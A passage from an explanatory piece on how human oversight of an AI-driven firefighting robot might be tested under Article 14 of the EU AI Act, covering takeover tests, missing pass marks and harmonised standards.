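| Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension questions like those for the navigators | Answers that are right but too late |
| Override or stop it | Takeover tests | Timing, if the scenes are paused |

None of these measures has an official pass mark. If operators catch 12 of a robot's 20 mistakes, Article 14 gives no way to determine whether that is effective oversight. Harmonised standards could settle such questions, because the law presumes that a system built to them complies. The European Parliament's timeline lists only one so far, a standard on how companies manage quality, published in October 2026.

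A manufacturer could still use these tests as evidence, and results from firefighters in a smoke-filled training building would be stronger than results from students at a screen. Ratings of trust or satisfaction would add very little. Article 14 also doesn't require a reason for each action. A brigade might satisfy much of the article without any explanations on the tablet if its operators knew from good records where the robot fails and could stop it in time.
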